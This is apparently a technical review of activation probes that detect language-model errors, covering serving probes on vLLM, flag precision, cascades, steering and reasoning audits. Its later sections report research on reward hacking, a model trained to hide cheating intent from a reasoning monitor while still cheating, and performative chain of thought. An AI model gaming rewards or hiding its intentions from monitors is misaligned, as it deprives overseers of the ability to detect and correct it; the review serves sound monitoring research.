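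The researchers tested 16 models on simple statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. For the third class, "neither true nor false", they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They also let two-class probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to produce a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set with both labels or no labels counted as "neither". The two-class probes still often classified statements about invented cities as true or false with high confidence. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. Of these, the researchers' own method, which also learns which tokens to read, transferred best between topics.

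Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposite directions in the activations, because their detectors for "true" and "false" do not point in exactly opposite directions. But detectors can differ in this way even if truth and falsehood are opposites. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 1) for unknown ones. A difference-of-means probe that separates true statements from an equal mix of the others has the direction (1.5, −0.5), and the matching probe for false statements has (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine between them is −0.8 instead of −1, only because each probe also separates its class from the unknown statements. The finding is better evidence for a distinct signal of ignorance than for an asymmetry between true and false.

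The researchers acknowledge that the invented names are a limitation. A probe may be detecting that "Staakess" is an odd string of letters, which would not help with a real town the model has never read about. If the third class holds up on natural examples, it would be useful in practice, because a system could look up statements labeled "unknown" and correct those labeled "false." It suits unassociated hallucinations well but would not help with associated ones, where the model has strong support for the wrong statement and even a perfect three-way probe of what the model has learned would label it true.

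### Which faults leave a readable signal

The table combines these findings with the results for individual faults. The ratings are rough, since the studies used different models, thresholds and definitions.

| Fault | Do probes catch it? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about a little-known subject | Usually | The model recalls little, and such activations look alike |
| Slip in a simple addition | Usually, in balanced tests | The activations contain partial information about the correct sum |
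| Fabricated name, date or citation in a long answer | Often | Many are guesses, but obscure true details can look similar |
| Wrong answer to a question the model can answer | Sometimes | Failed recall seems to leave a trace, though tests cover only short answers |
| Answer from memory when a document was supplied | Sometimes | The signal is weaker when both sources could supply the answer |
| Reliance on a source with an unsuitable method | Sometimes | A signal exists before the model reasons, then fades |
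| Failed attempt at a reasoning problem | Sometimes | The score mostly reflects the problem's difficulty |
| Reliance on impossible statistics among several sources | Rarely | The signal for bad numbers collapses when the model has several sources to weigh |
| Single step that ruins a long solution | Rarely | Guessing from position works about as well |
| False claim repeated from a document | Rarely | A provenance probe identifies the source, not whether it is right |
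| False fact with a strong link to a famous subject | Rarely | The model recalls it in much the same way as a true one |

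## Running a probe on live traffic

Most results so far come from stored activations, which researchers can score at any time. A live probe has to keep up with a model answering many people at once, and someone has to handle the flags it raises.

### Following one request

A company might host its own model and attach two probes to it. When an employee asks the model to summarize the customer retention thread, one probe checks the activations at the last token of the prompt for signs that a source used an unsuitable method. The other checks the activations at every token of the answer for signs of fabricated names and dates.

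*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes in this way. The library includes no trained probes, so the company supplies its own, along with a configuration file that lists the layers and token positions each one reads. Undercurrent then adds hooks to the model. These small functions run each time a layer finishes and copy the requested activations to the probe.

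This is simple with one user, but vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, handles many requests in a shared batch. In each step, the model processes a table with one row per token, drawn from whichever requests vLLM has scheduled. Some requests are still at the prompt stage, perhaps in several chunks, while others are adding one token to an answer. The same row position may therefore belong to different users in consecutive steps.

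Undercurrent therefore matches rows to requests again at every step. It uses vLLM's records of how many tokens of each request the model has already processed and how many are in the current step. Suppose the retention prompt has 600 tokens and the model has processed 598 of them. A second user's prompt has 40 tokens, and the model has processed all of these and five tokens of the answer. If the next step has two rows for the first request and one for the second, the rows match up like this:

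| Row | Request | Token | Part of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Retention thread | 599th | Prompt |
| 1 | Retention thread | 600th | Last token of the prompt |
| 2 | Second user | 46th | Sixth token of the answer |

The probe for unsuitable methods gets row 1, but the probe for fabricated names gets nothing from the retention request yet because the model hasn't started its answer.

A hook can also copy the wrong numbers. In vLLM, each layer of a Llama-type model returns the residual stream in two parts, which the next layer adds together. A hook that copies only the first part gets the output of the feed-forward network. This has the same length as the full activation, so the probe would still produce a score, but a meaningless one. Undercurrent adds the two parts together. To check the result, Khatri ran tiny test models in vLLM and in a simpler library, Hugging Face Transformers,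 and required the activations to agree to within 0.1 percent.

### Inline and background probes

An inline probe makes the model wait for its score, which lets it stop an answer. A background probe receives its activations through a queue while the model carries on writing. Khatri estimates the delay from inline probes as

added time per step ≈ Σ m(t_c + t_p)

The sum runs over the inline probes. For each probe, m is the number of activations it reads per step, t_c is the time to copy one activation, and t_p is the time to score it. The delay doesn't depend directly on model size. A probe adds delay once if it reads only the end of the prompt, and at every step if it reads every token of the answer.

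In tests with GPT-2 on a laptop processor, a probe with a small neural network took about 0.16 milliseconds per activation. Eight such probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7 percent of the 47 milliseconds the model needed to generate one. The model's overall speed with probes stayed within 7 percent of its speed without them. Several runs with probes were faster because of noise, so Khatri doesn't give a figure for the overall slowdown.

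We can infer little from these results about a large model on a GPU, where each step is much shorter. If a step took 10 milliseconds, the same 1.28 milliseconds would add 13 percent. Undercurrent also can't use CUDA graphs, which speed up a GPU by replaying a recorded sequence of operations, because the replay skips the hooks. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM plug-in that builds the copying into the recorded sequence, and they report only a small slowdown.

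If a background probe falls behind and its queue fills, Undercurrent can drop the oldest activation, drop the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested these options with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token. With both dropping options, the model kept its normal speed but the probe scored only about half of the activations. When the model had to wait, the probe scored all of them, but the model's speed fell by 53 percent. Dropping activations seems risky for a probe that looks for fabricated dates, because a dropped activation may be the one that reveals the error.

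An operator can set a time limit for inline probes. If the probe misses it, the system either lets the answer continue without a score (failing open) or stops the answer (failing closed). Khatri considers failing open appropriate for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and returns the probe to its default mode, which has no time limit. If the probe is slow rather than broken, this could make the delays longer. On vLLM, waiting for a slow probe also holds up every other request in the batch.

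### Why an answer stops late

Even an inline probe can't stop an answer instantly. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for stopped requests, so the model generates at least one more token, and possibly a few under heavy load. If the probe runs in a different process from the model, fetching the activations can add another step. In one of Khatri's tests, which used the simpler Transformers library, a probe for toxic language gave an insulting prompt a score of 0.991 before the model had generated anything, but the model still produced one token, a line break, before it stopped.

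The delay matters more for a probe that reads the answer. A model picks a token and computes that token's activations in the next step, so the user may already have seen the last digits of a fabricated year before the probe can score them. To prevent this, the system would have to hold back the latest few tokens until the probe has scored them.

### How many flags are right

At roughly the rates of Obeso and colleagues' best probe, 70 percent recall and 10 percent false positives, 1,000 entities with 50 fabricated ones produce 35 correct flags and 95 false ones. The probe's precision is then 35/130, or 27 percent. In general,

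precision = πr/(πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of entities that are fabricated, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. The next table shows how precision depends on the threshold and on how often the model makes things up. The figures for the stricter threshold assume that the scores of sound and fabricated entities are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Share fabricated | Precision at 70% recall, 10% false positives | Precision at 30% recall, 1% false positives |
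|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 23% |
| 5% | 27% | 61% |
| 20% | 64% | 88% |

When 5 percent of entities are fabricated, the stricter threshold more than doubles precision, but the probe misses 35 of the 50 fabricated entities instead of 15. Precision also falls as models fabricate less. If a new model fabricates 1 percent of its entities instead of 5 percent, about 93 percent of the flags from a probe that works exactly as well as before will be wrong.

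False alarms also add up over an answer. If an answer contains 20 correct names and dates and the probe's mistakes are independent, a 10 percent false positive rate gives an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one false flag. A 1 percent rate gives an 18 percent chance. At the 10 percent rate, a system that discarded every flagged answer would discard most of its good long answers.

A precision of 27 percent can still be useful if people use the flags only to choose what to check first. Checking entities at random would find one fabrication in every 20 checks, while checking only flagged ones would find one in about every four. The 870 unflagged entities would still include 15 fabricated ones, or 1.7 percent, compared with 5 percent of all entities.

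### Passing doubtful cases to a better checker

A cascade uses a probe, which takes little compute, for the easy cases and sends the rest to a checker that takes more, usually a second language model. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their cascade accepts anything the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags anything above the upper one, and sends everything in between to the language model.

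The evidence for cascades comes from probes for misuse and high-stakes conversations, not from probes for factual errors. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model needs for the same task, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. A cascade that sent 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors, by their weighted measure, than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that used about a fiftieth of Flash's compute also did better than Flash. Most of these differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, so the evidence that cascades save compute is stronger than the evidence that they improve detection. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a cascade outperformed both of its parts, and they estimated that a language model uses about a million times as much compute as a probe.

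The average cost of a cascade per case is

cost = c_p + d × c_m

where c_p is the cost of the probe, c_m is the cost of the language model and d is the share of cases sent to it. If the probe costs 1 unit, the language model 10,000 and d is 8 percent, the average is 801 units. The probe accounts for only one of these, so a company can save far more by sending fewer cases to the language model than by making the probe cheaper. A more expensive probe would easily pay for itself if it left fewer cases in doubt.

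A model with web search could be the second checker for fabricated names and dates. If Claude 4 Sonnet did as well on the 130 flags from the earlier example as on the errors that Obeso and colleagues planted, it would keep about 28 of the 35 correct flags and 15 of the 95 false ones, raising precision from 27 to 65 percent. The actual precision could be lower, because the probe and Claude might both wrongly flag an obscure but true detail.

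A second checker helps most with false alarms that are obvious to a careful reader. The probe by McKenzie and colleagues labelled the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency", and a language model could easily correct this. Misses are harder to fix because cases that score below the lower threshold never reach the second checker. Jokes about serious topics lowered the probe's score, which could cause such misses. In the example with 50 fabricated entities, the 15 that the probe missed would also never reach Claude.

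### Long inputs

Long texts can dilute the signal that a probe reads. If the suspicious token in the earlier attention probe example were one of 1,000 tokens instead of five, with the other relevance values and scores unchanged, its share of the weight would fall from 65 percent to 0.7 percent. The combined score would fall from 2.24 to −0.96, almost what it would be without the token.

Kramár and colleagues tested this by surrounding requests with entire code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. All but one of the probes in the table had been trained only on short prompts.

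| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum instead of average | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but its tendency to raise false alarms becomes severe in prompts this long.

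The window method is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

score = maxₜ v̄ₜ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its attention weight, and the sums run over the ten tokens ending at position t. Text outside the window can't dilute the average, and one stray token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum score.

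Training on long prompts worked as well as training on short ones but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit into the chips' memory. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to improve programs step by step, also found probe designs that resemble taking the maximum. Its best probe missed 4.8 percent of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of ordinary long prompts.

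The window probe fixed the problem with length but still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and 42 percent of those disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues also tested only what users send to a model. When a model writes a long report, the signal from one invented citation could also be diluted by the report's length, so the window method seems worth testing on model output too.

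### Probes that companies already use

Google's Gemini products now use misuse probes informed by the work of Kramár and colleagues. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring for misconduct, before review by other models and people. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, built probes that detect personal information for AI agents at the technology company Rakuten, as it describes in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*.

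None of these probes checks facts or reasoning, and no company seems to have publicly described using one that does. The closest examples are demonstrations and experiments. The plug-in by Ko and colleagues comes with two sample hallucination probes: one labels answers to scientific claims as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify, and the other estimates the risk of a hallucination before the model writes its first token. Goodfire used a hallucination probe as a reward signal while training Gemma-3-12B-IT, and reports 58 percent fewer hallucinations when the trained model also ran with the company's probe-based system. The probe still worked as a monitor after this training.

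Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) presented probes for reward hacking, in which a model scores highly on a task without doing what its developers wanted. The company says the probes run in real time and catch cases that language models miss when they read the chain of thought. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because the platform it offers customers includes live monitors (*Our Series B*).

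Demand for such monitors may grow as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and sees this as a reason to deploy monitors that read activations.

### Keeping a probe working

A probe is fitted to one version of one model. Further training can change the directions that carry information, and if the new activations have the same number of dimensions as the old ones, the old probe will keep producing scores without an error message. A company should therefore refit the probe and reset its threshold after each update. This needn't take long, since Brink and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one GPU to add a model, and the company can often reuse labels for text. But Roy and colleagues found no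 usable signal in models with fewer than 400 million parameters, so a company that moves a task to a very small model may lose its monitor.

Updates to the serving software can also disrupt the copying of activations. The first release of Undercurrent depends on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it supports only one minor version. It checks the version when it runs and raises an error if it finds an incompatibility, rather than silently copying the wrong activations.

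Even if the model and software stay the same, users may start asking about new subjects or a developer may change the prompt template. Khatri warns that a probe's precision and recall hold only on data similar to its test data. The share of entities that the probe flags is easy to track, but a change in this share is hard to interpret. If the share rises from 13 to 16 percent for the probe in the earlier example, the model may be fabricating twice as often, or the probe's false positive rate may have risen from 10 to about 13 percent. Someone has to check a sample of flags to find out which happened.

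Measuring recall takes more work because it requires checking entities that the probe didn't flag. In the example, only 1.7 percent of those were fabricated, so 500 checks would find about nine errors. That is too few for a precise estimate, but the checks could still reveal a serious decline in recall.

Companies also need to decide what to store. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model, took up about 33 terabytes for 3 billion tokens, even after compression. This is about 11 kilobytes per token, or 5.5 megabytes for a 500-token answer. Storing only the text and the probe's scores takes far less space, and the company can recompute the activations later if it keeps the version of the model that produced them. Activations also raise privacy concerns because they derive from what users write. Undercurrent's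 logs record only the activations' shape and number format.

Developers should also be careful about using a probe's score in training, because the model may learn to avoid being flagged without making fewer errors.

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that only exchanges text with a model through an API can't attach its own probe unless the provider allows it. The company could instead run an open model over the answers and probe that model, since probes can also detect errors in text that another model wrote. But it would have to pay to run a second model, and it would lose any information that only the original model's activations contain.

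## What can be done after a flag

When a probe flags a problem, the system around the model can withhold the answer, ask the model to try again, choose among several attempts, or change the activations while the model is still writing. The last option is the most ambitious because it tries to use what the probe detects to repair the model's computation.

### Withholding the answer

Models don't reliably withhold answers on their own. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group). The model itself declined to answer only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions and 27 percent of the answerable ones, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's behavior may be smaller than it looks, because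 many of the unanswerable questions asked for opinions or predictions. The probe may have recognized that style of question, and discussing a matter of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes selective answering, in which the model first writes an answer and a separate confidence estimator withholds it if confidence is below a threshold. An operator can adjust the threshold for each application, whereas a model trained to abstain has one fixed balance between answering and declining.

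Obeso and colleagues tried this with their probes on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the model and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know". With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9 to 50.4 percent, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1 to 19.1 percent. The table converts their results into answers per 1,000 questions.

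| Model | Correct, no probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

The probes removed 80 to 87 percent of the wrong answers, but also 46 to 71 percent of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that meaningfully reducing hallucinations means losing about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff they consider impractical for real use.

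Whether it is worth losing some correct answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how often the model is wrong. With Llama-3.3-70B, the system gave up 116 correct answers to avoid 454 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. But SimpleQA is very hard for these models. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 easier questions right and the probe withholds the same shares of correct and wrong answers. It would then lose about 490 correct answers to avoid 83 wrong ones, and a wrong answer would have to do about six times as much harm as a correct answer does good for this to be worthwhile.

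A threshold on the model's output confidence might do as well on short answers, but Obeso and colleagues didn't include one in this experiment. In the five larger models that Roy and colleagues tested, confidence beat probes by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC. (Their abstract gives a largest gap of 0.157, which doesn't match their table of scores.)

Kirin got a modest gain from a probe on logic puzzles. When the system kept only the 70 percent of answers it ranked highest, 92.6 percent were correct with a probe and 88.4 percent with simple text features alone. The version of the probe that reads only the start of the reasoning has the advantage of being available earlier, but it added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the finished answers' confidence and their agreement with other samples.

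A separate trained classifier is clearly better than the model itself at deciding whether to answer or decline when some questions have no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the model's highest score for any token that could begin an answer with its highest score for any token that could begin a refusal. By default, the model answers when the answer score is higher. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide instead, based on how much each of a few dozen attention heads and feed-forward networks contributed to the difference between the two scores. Across ten models and three datasets, the share of correct decisions rose from 69 to 81 percent, and the share of answerable questions that were declined fell from 32 to 12.7 percent. An existing detector that reads whole activations got about 79 percent of decisions right, so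 most of the gain seems to come from using a trained classifier, whichever activations it reads. The method doesn't help with wrong answers to answerable questions, which the study left out.

### Asking the model to try again

Asking the model to try again has worked best on single sums. Sun and colleagues ran their error probe on 685 addition steps in word problems. When the probe flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and repeated the equation up to the equals sign. The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best messages, the model fixed 21 of the wrong steps (11.8 percent) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Stronger wording did slightly worse: the model fixed 9 percent and made one correct step wrong.

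This looks like a small, harmless improvement, but it may do harm in ordinary use, because the test set contained similar numbers of right and wrong steps. In the earlier example of 10,000 ordinary sums, the probe raised 99 correct flags and 495 false ones. At the same rate of correction, trying again would fix about 12 errors, so it would do net harm if it spoiled more than 2.4 percent of the wrongly flagged sums. A test with only 22 wrongly flagged steps can't rule that out.

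When Yuan and colleagues had two Qwen2.5 models revise every solution to competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60 to 57 percent for the 3B model and from 70 to 67 percent for the 7B model. Using the probe to choose between the original and the revision only restored the original accuracy. Even with a perfect trigger, which requested a revision only when the solution was wrong, each model gained just one percentage point.

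These figures suggest that the model's revisions limit accuracy more than the probe does. The perfect trigger left the 3B model's correct solutions alone, so the revisions must have fixed only about 1 of the 40 percentage points of wrong solutions. If revising everything fixed the same solutions, it must also have spoiled about 4 of the 60 points of correct ones. A better probe could therefore prevent the damage but could hardly raise accuracy above its level without revision. Sun and colleagues had an easier task, because their probe pointed to the exact step and the model only had to repeat one addition. Probes for longer solutions rarely locate the faulty step, so it's unclear how this approach could extend to those solutions.

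### Choosing among several attempts

Another option is to generate several solutions and keep the one the probe scores as least likely to be wrong. Yuan and colleagues compared this with random choice and with majority vote, which keeps the most common final answer. "Best possible" is the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

| Model and attempts | Random | Probe | Majority vote | Best possible |
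|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 3 attempts | 59% | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| 3B, 8 attempts | 60% | 63% | 67% | 84% |
| 3B, 12 attempts | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| 7B, 3 attempts | 71% | 71% | 71% | 84% |
| 7B, 8 attempts | 70% | 73% | 76% | 91% |
| 7B, 12 attempts | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

With 12 attempts by the 3B model, choosing the answer with the probe gave 62 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for majority vote. This is consistent with the earlier comparison of attempts at the same problem, in which the probe's AUROC fell from about 0.95 to about 0.65.

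The probe therefore ranks problems better than it ranks attempts at the same problem. A system could instead use it to decide which problems get 12 attempts, then choose the answers to those problems by majority vote. This could save a lot of compute, since most easy problems don't need a vote. This approach would still fail on problems where the model usually makes the same mistake.

### Steering the model away from the error

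If a direction in the activations separates wrong reasoning from right, removing it might make the reasoning right. Yuan and colleagues tested this by changing each activation h to

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length one, and α is the strength. Take an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (1, 0). A strength of 1 gives (0, 1), which deletes the component along the direction. A strength of 2 reverses it, giving (−3, 1), and a strength of 8 gives (−21, 1), which is probably unlike anything the model normally computes. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53 percent to 55 or 56 percent at strengths up to 5, then fell to 47 percent at 8. The best result for the 7B model was 64 percent, compared with 60 without steering. Picking the best of five strengths afterwards exaggerates the benefit, so there may be no real gain.

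Roy and colleagues got an even more negative result. They steered seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers to TriviaQA questions. None of the six strengths they tried, three in each direction, turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Exactly zero corrections is hard to believe, because Roy and colleagues report it even when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, which should make some wrong answers right by chance. They also don't report how often steering changed an answer at all, so the intervention may have been too weak or may not have worked as intended. They steered at only one token position and one layer. Simhi and colleagues did use steering to correct some errors on questions whose answers the model knew.

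### Steering in medical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of steering on a more practical task. Models read 400 messages and case descriptions and had to recognize the 144 in which a patient faced a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B caught 65 of the hazards (45 percent), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

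The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but it calculates the gap by subtracting a recall from an AUROC, which are different measures. The model's measured recall also rose from 45 to 73 percent when a better program was used to read its answers, because the first program had missed many warnings phrased in the third person. The probe's score needs some caution too, because doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognized which cases the doctors had written would have an AUROC of 0.83.

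The next table shows how many missed hazards each intervention fixed and how many previously caught hazards it caused the model to miss. Steerling-8B is a model with a layer in which each unit stands for a named medical concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many distinct features.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
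| Steerling: set hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: set random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise 20 hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add "caught minus missed" direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: add "caught minus missed" direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

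Steering along the direction from missed to caught hazards clearly helped only at the highest strength, 10, where it raised the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80. There was no random control at that strength, but at strength 5 steering along a random direction caused more misses than it fixed, so the effect is probably real. These counts leave out the 256 harmless cases, where steering would also have raised false alarms if it simply made the model warn more often.

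### Why detection doesn't give control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, measured how far the directions that detect a problem differ from the one that changes behaviour. They used Gemma 2 2B and questions about invented subjects, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated invented subjects from real ones. But when they pushed the activations along the difference between the two groups' averages, the model refused less often and fabricated more. They built a second direction from words that open cautious answers. It also separated the groups, but it was at 83 degrees, almost a right angle, to the direction that promotes refusals.

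Steering with this second direction turned 15 degrees towards refusal seemed to help, though the rotation may not be the reason. On 30 questions with subtle inventions, such as a made-up treaty, refusals rose from 13 to 60 percent, with one wrong refusal on 55 questions about real subjects. But that test didn't include the unrotated direction. In an earlier, easier test on 20 invented subjects, the unrotated direction produced 85 percent refusals and the rotated one 90 percent, a difference of one question. The same steering also worked poorly on the 9B version of the model. A system with such a good detector wouldn't need steering anyway, because it could replace the answer with "I don't know".

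Nguyen and colleagues offer one explanation for why models answer anyway. In their models, the components that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised the share of answerable questions it refused from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. The model mainly became more cautious, and its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart hardly changed (d′, a measure from signal detection theory, rose from 1.00 to 1.07). Even a thousandfold amplification didn't eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

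A more basic limit on steering is that a flag can mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. Steering towards a refusal or a warning avoids this problem because the target is known. If a model has never learned who refereed a match, no direction in its activations can supply the name. Steering is most likely to work when the model can already produce the right answer, as with the questions Simhi and colleagues classed as known.

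### Patching in activations from a correct attempt

Activation patching can in principle supply the missing content, because it copies activations from a successful run. Yuan and colleagues inserted activations from a correct trace into a new attempt at problems that a model solved only some of the time.

| Change to the activations | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
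| Replace with those from a correct trace | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, 30% from a correct trace | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, 50% from a correct trace | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, strength 0.5 | 65% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects how well the reasoning is going but can't redirect it. This may be true, but the blending results are weak evidence for it. Two traces on the same problem use different words in different places, so an activation from one trace may not fit the text of the other. Blending them could ruin the output whether or not the error signal has a causal role. Pradhan and Goley avoided this problem in their experiment on the analyst's message by restoring activations from a run on identical text.

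Subtracting the error direction is a more relevant test, and it raised the 7B model's accuracy by 14 points. All the percentages for this model are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests the test used about 15 problems, so the improvement may amount to two more correct answers. The experiment is too small to show whether the direction matters. Patching would also be awkward as a live repair because it needs a correct trace to copy from, and a system that could identify a correct trace could use its answer directly.

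### Sending the case to an outside check

The evidence best supports using a flag to decide what to check by means other than asking the model to reconsider. Roy and colleagues recommend pairing detection with abstention or a document search, and Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that refers likely errors to a person.

For simple sums, the outside check can be a short program that recomputes each equation. Such a program would have corrected all 178 errors that Sun and colleagues' probe flagged, while the model's own second try corrected 21. But the program could also check every equation without a probe. Probes are most useful where checking everything would take too many resources.

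The number of flags also limits this approach. In the SimpleQA experiment, the Llama-3.3-70B probe withheld about 570 of every 761 answers. Sending these to a person or a search tool could recover the 116 correct answers among them, but checking three quarters of all answers would save little work. For questions this hard, searching for documents every time would make more sense.

A weak early signal can still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. Before the first token, Roy and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.66 in models with at least 1.4 billion parameters. That is too low to justify refusing to answer, but it may be enough to justify a document search, since an unnecessary search usually adds only a short delay.

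Referring flagged answers to a person is still only a proposal, however. None of these experiments measured whether human reviewers catch more errors by checking flagged answers than by checking the same number of answers at random.

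## Using probe output to audit a model's reasoning

A reviewer of a flagged answer will usually want to know how the model reached it, but the model's written reasoning doesn't always show this. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' reliance on their stated reasoning varied with the task and model size, and warns against treating a trace as a literal transcript. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading traces even on naturally worded questions, though it describes them as rare. It concludes that written reasoning is better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

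Training can also make a reasoning trace less revealing. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention but continued to cheat. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The researchers therefore advise against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

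The problem may grow with newer models. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A probe's flag adds only a number to this evidence. Some newer tools give an auditor more detail.

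### Following the answer through the trace

One of these tools uses a probe to estimate, at each point in the reasoning, which answer the model will eventually give. *Reasoning Theater* compares this probe with two other methods on multiple-choice questions. The probe is an attention probe trained on activations from randomly chosen opening portions of traces, so that it works at any point. It predicts the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The second method, forced answering, cuts the reasoning short and makes the same model answer immediately. The third uses a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the trace so far and reports the answer the model has committed to, or "N/A" if there is none.

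The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps. On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the text monitor could. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers call the first pattern "performative" reasoning, because the model writes as though it were still working out an answer that is already predictable.

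To measure this, the researchers compared how fast the accuracy of two methods rises over the trace:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over a trace and the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.95, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the performativity is 0.50. The table shows average results, with a second column that uses forced answering instead of the probe.

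| Model and questions | Probe vs. text monitor | Forced answer vs. text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is sharp for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figures for science questions are more than half of those for recall. The measure also doesn't count a constant gap, so performativity would be zero even if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout.

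Part of the gap is due to the monitor's instructions. Because the monitor can reply "N/A", its early accuracy measures whether the text has revealed an answer rather than whether a knowledgeable reader could predict one. Someone who knows history, for example, could often guess the model's answer to a history question without seeing any reasoning.

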